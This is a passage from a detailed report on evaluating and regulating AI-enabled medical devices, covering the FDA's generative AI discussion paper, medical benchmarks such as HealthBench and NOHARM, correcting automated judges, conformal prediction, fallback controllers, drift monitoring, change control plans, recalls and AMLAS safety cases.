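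Innolitics favours another of the paper's ideas, accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The firm sells services to manufacturers, who would benefit from lower costs before launch. Commentators disagree about the law. Lenz thinks the proposals for development and premarket testing fit existing processes, whereas Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new legislation.

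Lenz makes the most basic criticism, in a blog post rather than a comment to the agency. She writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that both need acceptance criteria. Those criteria should come from design inputs, the regulatory term for requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose output varies. She argues that this question should come before the others.

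The gap is real, but hazard analysis can fill part of it. A team can't specify the wording of a good report, but it can specify facts that a report must contain and statements it must not make. For the report drafter, with invented limits, the requirements might include:

- For adults with an untreated pneumothorax, at least 90% of drafts mention it.
- At most 1% of drafts describe a finding that is not on the X-ray.
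- For at least 99% of X-rays, five drafts agree on whether there is a pneumothorax.
- No draft recommends a drug dose.

Testing alone could never confirm the last requirement, but a conventional filter could block any draft that contains a dose, and developers can check the filter with ordinary software tests. A developer can go further and keep the clinical decision out of the language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as conversing freely with patients but following a fixed protocol underneath. The case for such a design is stronger when requirements for free text are harder to write.

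### Repeating and rewording the question

Testing a system with one wording of each question measures its average accuracy, but users may ask the same question in different words. If a system is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers at least one of five rewordings incorrectly is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

A system's errors may not be independent. Suppose two systems are each tested on 100 questions, with five wordings of each question, and each system gets 10 of the 500 answers wrong. The first fails on the same two questions in every wording, so it answers the other 98 correctly in all five. The second makes its errors at random, so it answers only about 90 questions correctly in all five wordings. If the questions have short answers, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", asking the second system three times and taking the majority answer would cut its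 error rate from 2% to about 0.1%. This would not help the first system, whose developer has to find out what the two questions have in common.

A team should therefore separate the two sources of variation by first running each question several times in identical form and then running the rewordings. Many systems have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation between identical runs but doesn't make the system consistent across rewordings. The test should use the same temperature as the final product.

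Five runs also miss many occasional errors. If the system gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 1 time in 20, five runs have only a 23% chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Running that many is practical for the few dozen questions that the hazard analysis identifies as most dangerous. Repeated runs show how the system responds to one question and do not replace testing on a larger sample of patients.

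A system that ignores the question can still give consistent answers, so the team should add pairs in which a small change ought to alter the answer. A question about a painkiller may need a different answer if the patient is 34 weeks pregnant. As in any metamorphic test, a clinician should confirm beforehand which changes matter.

### HealthBench and newer benchmarks

At an advisory meeting in 2024, FDA scientist Aldo Badano outlined three ways to evaluate generative systems: standard benchmarks, human experts and other models. HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, is the best-known medical benchmark and combines all three. A group of 262 doctors wrote marking criteria for its 5,000 conversations about health, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks each answer against them.

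Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a question about chest pain, an answer might earn 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for using plain language, and lose 8 for suggesting taking a painkiller first. An answer that advised emergency care in plain language but suggested taking a painkiller first would get 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

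An answer can lose points on HealthBench for omitting something that is merely useful, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers are wrong. A high score also doesn't rule out dangerous answers. A developer who wants to use HealthBench as evidence should separately report scores on the criteria that correspond to its own system's hazards, such as whether the system recognised emergencies.

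Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marking with doctors' marking on 34 criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the marker's positive decisions that were right with the share of all true positives it found, and averaged it over "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and did better than the average doctor in five of the seven subject areas. It was therefore about as good a marker as one doctor, but doctors often disagreed with each other. The comparison didn't cover the thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

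The best model at publication, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o from the year before. On a harder subset the best score was 32%, which GPT-5 raised to 46% in August 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since, so these scores describe the state of the art in 2025. When the researchers drew 16 answers to each question and counted only the worst, o3's score fell by about a third, so an average over single answers can hide how poor a model's worst answers are.

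MedHELM, which Suhana Bedi and colleagues published later in May 2025, covers 121 medical tasks and uses a jury of language models to mark open-ended answers. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). The models tested scored higher on writing clinical notes (0.73 to 0.85) than on supporting clinical decisions (0.56 to 0.72).

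*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) accepts that one score per conversation, as in HealthBench, can be a fair measure of competence, but argues that it doesn't show where the conversation went wrong. Its benchmark, MedMistake-Bench, turns individual mistakes from conversations into short questions, which doctors have validated. These questions are useful to a developer repairing a model, but they can't be used to estimate how often a product will go wrong, because only questions that some model failed were included.

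NOHARM, a benchmark that David Wu and colleagues published in December 2025, comes closer to measuring hazards. It uses 100 real questions from primary-care doctors to specialists, and experts rated the harm or benefit of 4,249 possible actions. The worst of 31 models gave severely harmful advice in 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as not ordering a necessary test, so a search for false statements would have missed most of them. Safety scores correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with scores on existing benchmarks, which accounted for about 40% of the differences in safety between models.

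### Correcting an automated judge

The FDA paper allows a language model to be the judge if it meets the same expectations of independence as a human expert. According to Innolitics, that means independence from both the manufacturer and the developer of the product's underlying model. GPT-4.1 would presumably not qualify to judge a product built on another OpenAI model, and it might overlook errors that both models make.

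Even an independent judge distorts the error rate. Suppose 25 of the report drafter's 500 drafts for the day (5%) are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong drafts (20) and 5% of the 475 good ones (about 24). It therefore reports an error rate of 8.75%, and more than half of the drafts it flags are good.

If the judge's own error rates are known, the developer can recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

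Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 0.05. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for surveys that use an imperfect medical test, and the same formula applies here.

The correction also matters when a developer compares two versions. If an update reduced the true error rate by 40%, from 5% to 3%, the judge's uncorrected rate would fall by only 17%, from 8.75% to 7.25%.

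The weak point is the judge's false-flag rate, which the developer has to estimate by having doctors mark some of the same drafts. If the judge flags 10 of 200 drafts that doctors consider good, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. With those two values, the formula gives true error rates of nearly 8% and zero, respectively. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either way would take about 1,800 good drafts marked by doctors. By marking that many drafts, doctors could estimate the drafter's error rate just as precisely without a judge. This marking is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the judge and its error rates stay the same for new versions and new kinds of patient.

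In a single test, it is better to use the judge to choose which drafts the doctors read. Suppose it sorts 10,000 drafts into 875 flagged and 9,125 unflagged, and doctors mark 500 from each pile. They would find errors in about 46% of the flagged sample and 1.1% of the unflagged one. Weighting each share by the size of its pile gives 5% again, with a margin of about 0.9 points either way, compared with nearly 1.4 points if the doctors marked 1,000 drafts chosen at random from all 10,000. The weighted estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, though its margin would be wider.

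Simple agreement is as misleading for a judge as for human readers. Innolitics describes auditing a judge against an acceptance rate above 95%. The judge in the example would fail because it agrees with the doctors on 94% of drafts, yet a judge that approved every draft would agree on 95%. The team should report how many wrong drafts the judge caught and how many good ones it flagged, with separate counts for the errors that matter most, such as a missed pneumothorax.

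### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the data used to train the model. This is the same fault as having a patient in both the training and the test set, but it is harder to rule out. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that developers of medical products often have little insight into a supplier's training data. They therefore can't check for overlap by comparing lists, as they could with patients. HealthBench has been on the internet since its publication, so later models could have been trained on it.

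A team can check for contamination, where the training data included the benchmark's questions, by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. If a system gets 92% of 300 public questions right but only 84% of 300 new ones, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions may be harder. The team can test this by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If the older model shows no gap, contamination is the more likely cause.

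The team can also change a detail in a public question so that the right answer changes. A model that has memorised the question may still give the old answer. Neither check can prove that the model didn't see the benchmark in training. It is safer to use questions the model can't have seen. According to WSGR, the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep secret test sets. Even a secret set becomes less reliable if developers can submit many versions of a model and see the scores.

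The FDA lists contamination as one of three faults in public benchmarks. Another is saturation, where most systems score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The third is that the questions may not represent the patients who will use the device.

### Whether scores predict results with real users

In a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, volunteers using chatbots did worse than those using their usual sources, such as a Google search. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three groups each used a different language model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases,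 and were no better than the fourth group at deciding where to seek help.

Transcripts showed that people often left out important symptoms, and that the models usually offered several suggestions, leaving users to choose among them. Neither problem arises in an exam question that contains all the relevant facts. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results predicted poorly where people would fail.

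If the actors in the FDA's third approach to clinical confirmation learned the case and mentioned every symptom, they would test the chatbot under the same favourable conditions as an exam. Members of the public who have read only a short scenario would be a better choice, although even they are not ill or frightened.

A study from Kenya had a better result. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) evaluated a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study.

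Both studies used GPT-4o, so its benchmark scores were the same in each. It helped clinicians who already knew what to record, but not members of the public who had to decide which details of a written scenario to mention. The models in both studies date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but higher scores on questions that already include all the relevant details are not evidence of that.

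A radiologist using the report drafter may sign a wrong draft. The developer can measure how often this happens with the method used for automation bias, by inserting errors into some drafts at random and counting how many remain in the signed reports. If 5% of 500 drafts a day are wrong and radiologists correct 80% of those, five wrong reports a day would still reach patients' records. The developer should compare that number with how many wrong reports the same radiologists sign when they write them from scratch.

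## Checking the model while it is in use and when it changes

Before release, testers know the diagnosis of every patient in the test set. Once in use, the model assesses one patient at a time, before anyone knows the right answer. A device can still withhold a doubtful answer and leave the case to a person or a simpler program.

### Declining to answer

The simplest rule for marking a case as "unsure" uses the model's own score. Suppose the pneumothorax device makes about 50 errors on the day's 500 X-rays, an error rate of 9.9%. It gives 40 of the X-rays a score between 0.4 and 0.6, close to its threshold of 0.5, and misclassifies 18 of them. If it marks those 40 as "unsure", about 32 errors remain among the other 460 X-rays, an error rate of 6.9%.

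The developer then has to decide what happens to the 40 X-rays labelled "unsure". If they all move up the queue, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.4. The label is useful only if somebody treats those X-rays differently, for example by glancing at each one as it arrives. The test plan should also limit how many X-rays the device may decline, because accuracy measured on the accepted images leaves out the rest, as it did in the Thai clinics.

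A score near the threshold identifies only one kind of unreliable result, because the network produces a score for any image. A child's chest or a knee sent by mistake might score 0.97. Ordinary code can catch many such files by reading the body part and the patient's age from the file's labels. For the rest, developers use detectors for unfamiliar inputs. One common type represents each X-ray by the activity of the network's last layers, as the clustering method for finding weak subgroups does. It measures how far the new X-ray is from the nearest training X-rays, and if the distance exceeds a cut-off, the device gives no result.

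Most of the X-rays such a detector rejects may be ordinary. A cut-off that rejects 1% of ordinary X-rays will reject 5 of them a day. If 1 X-ray in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of those, only about 8% of its rejections are correct, and staff may stop paying attention to them. The detector can also miss differences that the network has learned to ignore. The team should test it on images that hospitals do submit by mistake, such as side views and children's X-rays, because unrelated images, such as photographs of cats, would be too easy to detect.

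### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a guaranteed error rate to the decision to answer or decline. The device gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. For an error allowance of 5%, the steps are:

1. Collect 999 X-rays with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
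2. For each one, take the probability the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. A collapsed lung that scored 0.7 gets 0.3.
3. Sort the 999 results. The cut-off is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new X-ray, do the same subtraction for each possible answer, and list every answer whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the device lists any answer with a probability of at least 0.2. An X-ray that scores 0.9 for "collapsed" gets only that answer. One that scores 0.4 gets both answers, which amounts to declining to answer.

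The new X-ray and the 999 calibration cases make 1,000. If they all come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. That is why the 950th is chosen. This holds whatever the quality of the model, although a poor model declines more often.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hide failures on a rare condition. A device that always answered "not collapsed" would be right for 98% of the hospital's X-rays and would satisfy a 5% error allowance while missing every case. Calibrating on collapsed lungs alone fixes this, because the list then omits "collapsed" for at most about 5% of them on average. Collecting 999 cases would take this hospital 100 days. Using the 95th smallest score from 99 cases gives the same average guarantee, but the share of collapsed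 lungs for which the list includes "collapsed" varies more from one calibration set to another. It will usually be within about 4 percentage points of 95%, compared with 1.4 points for 999 cases.

The counting argument fails under distribution shift because the new X-ray no longer comes from the same source as the others. Suppose the hospital buys portable machines that produce blurrier images, and the true answer exceeds the cut-off on 15% of them. The device's stated error rate is still 5%, but its real error rate on these images is 15%, and the team can detect the difference only by using X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The team has to recalibrate when the machines, the patients or the model change.

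### Handing over to a simpler controller

An insulin pump can't avoid making a treatment decision, since giving no insulin is also one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a solution. A complex controller normally runs the system, a monitor checks each of its commands, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a command could lead to danger.

Suppose a learned controller chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, and the patient's glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL. Glucose is now 120, and 0.6 units from earlier doses are still working. In the monitor's worst case, each unit lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL, so the earlier doses alone could bring it down to 75. That leaves room for less than 0.07 more units. If the learned controller chooses 0.3, the monitor blocks the dose, and the simple controller pauses the pump until the danger has passed and then delivers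 a preset background rate.

The monitor has to predict where glucose is heading, because stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body. It also needs a cautious estimate of insulin's effect. If it used an average drop of 50 per unit, it would allow 0.4 units, and a patient whose glucose drops by 75 per unit could fall to 45.

The monitor and the simple controller are short programs, so engineers can review every line and prove their properties far more easily than those of a large network. The learned controller then needs less evidence of safety, but engineers still have to show that it treats patients well. Two weaknesses remain. People with type 1 diabetes who go without insulin for several hours can develop a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so a paused pump needs an alarm and a time limit. Both controllers also depend on the same glucose sensor. If it reads 150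 when the true level is 80, the monitor will approve a dose it should block.

The team should also record how often the simple controller takes over. If the simple controller runs the pump for a fifth of the day, patients' results depend heavily on it, and a study of the learned controller alone would not show how the whole product performs.

### Counting flags and counting misses

These safeguards act on individual cases, but a gradual decline shows up only in totals. The easiest total to watch is the number of flags. The example device should flag about 58 of 500 X-rays a day, with a standard deviation of about 7. A control chart, used in factories since the 1920s, raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. For this device, the limits are about 37 and 80 flags a day, and the count should fall outside them by chance about once a year.

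| Situation | Flags per day | Missed cases per week, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Device works as tested | 58 | 4 |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 83 | 4 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 56 | 21 |
| Alarm limits | 37 and 80 | 10 |

The chart will probably show the fall in specificity within a day or two. It will not show the far more dangerous fall in sensitivity, because most flags are false alarms and the number of false alarms has not changed. Averaging the counts over about 80 days could in theory reveal a difference of two flags a day, but by then the device would have missed about 190 extra collapsed lungs. A slight drop in the number of patients with the condition would produce the same count.

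A week of confirmed diagnoses is enough to show that the device is missing too many collapsed lungs. It should miss about 4 of 70, and 21 misses are far more than chance would explain. Someone therefore has to keep labelling outcomes after release, and the hospital and the manufacturer should agree beforehand who does it and who pays.

When a device only sorts the queue, labels are easy to get because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. Radiologists can miss the same cases as the device, so the team should also check which patients later needed a drain. Monitoring matters most if the hospital uses the device to rule patients out, but nobody would then read the unflagged X-rays, so those X-rays would have no labels. A radiologist could read a random 500 of the roughly 3,100 unflagged X-rays each week. That sample would contain fewer than one missed case on average if the device worked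 as tested, and three or four if its sensitivity had fallen to 70%, so it could take several weeks to confirm a drop.

A model that predicts preventable events also appears less accurate as the hospital gets better at using its warnings to prevent them. If nurses act on 100 correct sepsis warnings and prevent 40 of the cases, the records will count those 40 warnings as false alarms.

### Drift in hospital data

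In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the agency noted that the usual retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists triggers for reassessment among the topics for comment, and notes that the request set no new expectations. A manufacturer therefore still has to choose and defend its own alarm limits.

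Some monitoring needs no labels because it compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues tested this in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, using the records of about 143,000 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted deaths. Their monitor detected shifts linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital, where patients had been admitted from and which laboratory tests they had. Retraining the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records ended in 2020, so the researchers tested the monitor on past data rather than in live use.

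Such an alarm doesn't always mean patients are at risk. Ali Kore and colleagues reported in 2024 that the pandemic changed the chest X-rays at a Toronto hospital network enough to set off detectors, yet their model's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm, because the meaning of a sign can change while the images look the same. Monitoring inputs is best used to decide when to label more cases, and the labels then show whether the model needs to change.

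### Planning changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a device sold in the United States may need to submit a new application to the FDA each time if it has no change control plan. Such a plan lets the agency authorise specified changes along with the original device. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is not binding, but Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, warn that departing from an authorised plan can put a manufacturer in breach of the law.

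A plan for the pneumothorax device could cover retraining on more X-rays to raise sensitivity, or adding a new make of portable machine. It could not cover using the device to rule patients out, because that is a new intended use. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance has a similar example, a program that flags X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube. The manufacturer retrains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs too, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The change still needs a new application because the plan didn't include it. In another example, the plan included the change, but the manufacturer used a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so that change also needs a new application.

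The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves or adapt to each hospital. However, local versions require more testing. If 50 hospitals each have their own version and each version needs 390 untreated cases to confirm its sensitivity, the manufacturer has to label 19,500 cases.

According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in the first one, but it does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would also bring plans for predefined changes into European device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. This limits innovation, but it also makes the plans safe to authorise, because a manufacturer cannot set acceptance criteria for a change it has not foreseen.

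### What a retrained model has to repeat

Retraining can change every weight, so most evidence about the old weights no longer applies. For the pneumothorax device, the plan could assign the work as follows.

| Evidence about the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the file-reading code | Rerun automatically and expect identical results |
| Sensitivity and specificity, overall and by subgroup | Measure again |
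| Drain-pasting tests, metamorphic tests and proofs | Run again, since they concern the weights |
| Cut-offs for declining to answer | Recalculate from the new model's scores |
| Alarm limits for monitoring | Recalculate from the new error rates |
| Studies with clinicians | Repeat if the output or its errors change in ways clinicians would notice |

The 2024 text calls for manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original can reveal small losses that add up over several updates. A device that started with a sensitivity of 97% could lose two percentage points in each of three updates and end at 91%, even though each new version might look acceptable compared with the previous one.

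If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. The guidance allows the test to be repeated if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if the cause was a full disk, for example, but a manufacturer that can explain away a failure gets a second chance to pass by luck. An outside judge should therefore see the explanation before the test is repeated. The manufacturer should also state in the plan when it will return to the previous version if the new one performs badly in use.

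A published example comes from Fibresolve, a program that reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the manufacturer's staff, compared versions 1 and 2 on the same 300 patients. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these are missing, as they were for 29 patients, the program uses version 1 instead.

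| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The versions disagreed on only 10 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them, which could still be due to chance. The plan required version 2 to meet the same limits as the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to be no more than 10 points worse than version 1. It passed, with a 95% interval for the change in sensitivity from −1.2 to +9.1 points. But 10 points is about a quarter of a sensitivity of 41%, so the plan protects patients from a disastrous update but could allow one that misses noticeably more of them.

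### Using one test set again and again

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise, because only the patients that the versions classify differently affect the result. If each Fibresolve version had been tested on a separate group of 300 patients, the margin of error for the change in sensitivity would have been about 15 points either way instead of 5.

However, developers who reuse a test set learn something about it from each result, even if they never see an image. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function. A team could now tune version 3 to these particular patients without improving it much for anyone else. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

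A test set can also become outdated. The Fibresolve patients entered the source registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so their data provide little evidence of how either version performs on the newest scanners. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they will add to older data or replace it so that the results reflect current patients and care.

Running the old and new versions on the same fresh patients keeps the precision and avoids both problems. A hospital with ten untreated collapsed lungs a day can collect 390 new cases in 39 days, which is practical for a yearly update. If collecting enough cases is impractical, as it may be for a rare disease, the developer can keep the old test set, have an independent team run the tests and reveal only whether each version passed, and replace part of the set every year.

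### When a supplier changes something

Manufacturers do not control every change. A hospital's X-ray machine may get new image-processing software overnight, and the developer of the report drafter may find that its supplier has updated the underlying language model. A change control plan doesn't solve this by itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that such a plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement.

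The manufacturer can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 test X-rays through the drafter every night. If the findings normally differ between runs in about 2 drafts, but one night they differ in 15, something upstream has probably changed, and the manufacturer can stop the product before it is used for patients the next morning.

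The FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises the idea of master files for foundation models, as Lenz notes. A master file is a confidential document that a supplier gives to the agency and device manufacturers can refer to without reading. It would help the regulator understand an update, but manufacturers would still have to test the finished product because they would have no new information about what had changed.

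### What recalls show

Recalls, which remove or correct products that break the law or could harm people, give some idea of what goes wrong after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

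Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both validate more and make fewer mistakes. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

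The counts also include faults unrelated to machine learning. Many devices on the FDA's list are scanners and other machines in which the model is one part, and 27 of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a model is unlikely to have caused. Recalls early in a device's life are probably overrepresented too, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* looked at the causes that manufacturers reported for 162 recalls. Half were faults in the design of the software or device, which better verification before release might have caught. Only 7 recalls fell into the two categories for software changes, although the study says such changes also contributed substantially. Manufacturers were still investigating the causes of another 37.

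None of the recorded causes was drift, but this doesn't show that drift is harmless. The categories don't include it, and a manufacturer recalls a device only after somebody notices a problem. If a device's sensitivity fell from 94% to 70% at a hospital that counted only how many cases it flagged, the device would not appear in these figures.

### Approving sooner and watching more closely

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices in return for more monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's reason is that no test before release can cover everything users will ask an open-ended system. Monitoring could include repeating benchmarks and having clinicians review sampled outputs. Long studies before release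 also delay patients' access to useful devices.

Whether monitoring can make up for thin evidence before authorisation depends on how much harm occurs before it finds a problem. Suppose the FDA authorised the pneumothorax device on thin evidence and its true sensitivity was 70%. Monitoring against confirmed diagnoses would reveal the problem within a week, after 21 misses at one hospital. If the device only sorts the queue and 1 in 200 of the missed patients suffers serious harm, the expected number seriously harmed is about 0.1. If the hospital uses it to rule patients out and 1 in 5 suffers serious harm, the expected number is about four in the first week, and the problem would take longer to find because those patients' images would not be routinely read. In breast screening, cancers that a reader missed may take two years to appear, so monitoring would find problems far too late to replace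 a trial.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. MedTech Dive says manufacturers would be responsible for it, and a manufacturer that finds a fault has to pay to correct it. The record so far is not encouraging. Only 2 of the 15 eye-imaging products in the audit described earlier had any published evidence from after release, and Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows evidence from after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it.

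Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse without confirmatory data, which would give manufacturers a reason to collect it. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said in a Johns Hopkins news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that the choice was between proper human studies first and "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". The deadline would have to be short enough to matter but long enough for the outcomes to appear, which again favours conditions that doctors can confirm within days.

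Silent running, in which the device runs with its output hidden, weakens the case for approving narrow-task devices early. Five hospitals like the one in the example could collect 390 cases of untreated collapsed lung in eight days without any patient's care depending on an untested device. Accepting more uncertainty before release makes sense only for questions that silent running can't answer, such as what the public will ask a chatbot or how radiologists will behave after a year of using a device's drafts. Even then, the manufacturer should start with a few hospitals, set the alarm limits in advance and have someone outside the company label the outcomes.

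## Assembling the evidence and judging whether it suffices

When the pneumothorax team applies to sell its device, it has a hazard analysis, label checks, an accuracy test, software tests and a monitoring plan. A safety case connects these results to a conclusion. For example, it links 282 detections out of 300 to the limit of two cases of serious harm a year, which an accuracy report alone doesn't do. The developer states a claim about the whole device, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

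A reviewer can then dispute the evidence, its relevance, or the step from the smaller claims to the larger one. Faults in that step are the easiest to overlook. For example, the device could flag 94% of collapsed lungs within seconds and still leave patients worse off than before if radiologists began leaving unflagged X-rays until the end of the shift.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a process for building such a case. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages and label the 34 documents involved from A to HH. Each stage ends with a section of the argument, for which they supply a template.

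| Stage | What the team produces | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | Outside AMLAS |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness | Validation by expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three data sets and a log of how the team made them | Validation of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
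| 4. Learning | Candidate models, a chosen model and a log of decisions | Internal test by the developers |
| 5. Verification | A result for every requirement and a log of the methods | Verification by independent testers, using tests or proofs |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors and the results of integration tests | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios |

In the first stage, the pneumothorax team would start from the limit of two cases a year and decide how much of the task to assign to the model. The model can achieve less because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, so the team would record that the model's requirements depend on that reading.

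The second stage turns the model's share into numerical limits, such as a minimum sensitivity of 90%. The team can validate these limits by simulating a device that only just meets them. For example, the team could replay a month of the hospital's queue, flag 90% of the collapsed lungs and 15% of the other X-rays at random, and see how long patients would have waited. The simulation needs no trained model, so the team can discover that a limit is too loose before training one.

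In the third stage, Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model, including rare combinations of difficult conditions. This helps find weaknesses, but a test set full of hard cases underestimates the model's sensitivity in routine use, so the team should report results for those cases separately from results for consecutive patients.

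If no candidate model passes in the fourth stage, the team goes back to the data or to the requirements. Relaxing a requirement is legitimate if the requirement was stricter than necessary for the model's purpose, but it is also the easiest way to get a failing model through. A reviewer should check the logs for limits that changed after a test.

The fifth stage requires at least one test or proof per requirement, and more independence between developers and testers when the model is more critical. In the sixth, the team predicts what errors the model will make and shows that the rest of the system can tolerate them. It also monitors the assumptions made earlier. One example is a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians can override a system for diagnosing retinal disease.

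In AMLAS, the team validates the requirements and the data, and verifies the model. The team assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. No stage is devoted to showing that patients benefit, so a developer could complete all 34 documents for a device that doesn't help them. Hawkins and colleagues state that AMLAS covers only the learned component and that teams should use it alongside other standards.

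The process also leaves each team to justify how much evidence is enough, and some of its suggestions are weak. One of its examples of verification evidence is neuron coverage, which later experiments found to be a poor guide to test set quality.

### A safety case for the pneumothorax device

The top claim might be that when the hospital uses the device to sort adults' chest X-rays, missed flags contribute to at most two cases of serious harm a year. The table lists the supporting claims, with invented evidence. Its last column lists what the team knows that counts against each claim.

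| Claim | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitivity of 90% keeps harm within the limit | Hazard analysis and simulated queue | The 1-in-200 risk from waiting is an estimate |
| The test represents untreated patients in the queue | Consecutive X-rays, labelled by a panel | The panel can't see a collapse that the X-ray doesn't show |
| The model finds at least 90% of them | 282 of 300, interval 91% to 96% | Only 34 of 40 on portable machines |
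| The installed device behaves like the tested model | No changed flags on 15,000 X-rays | An update to an X-ray machine could alter the images |
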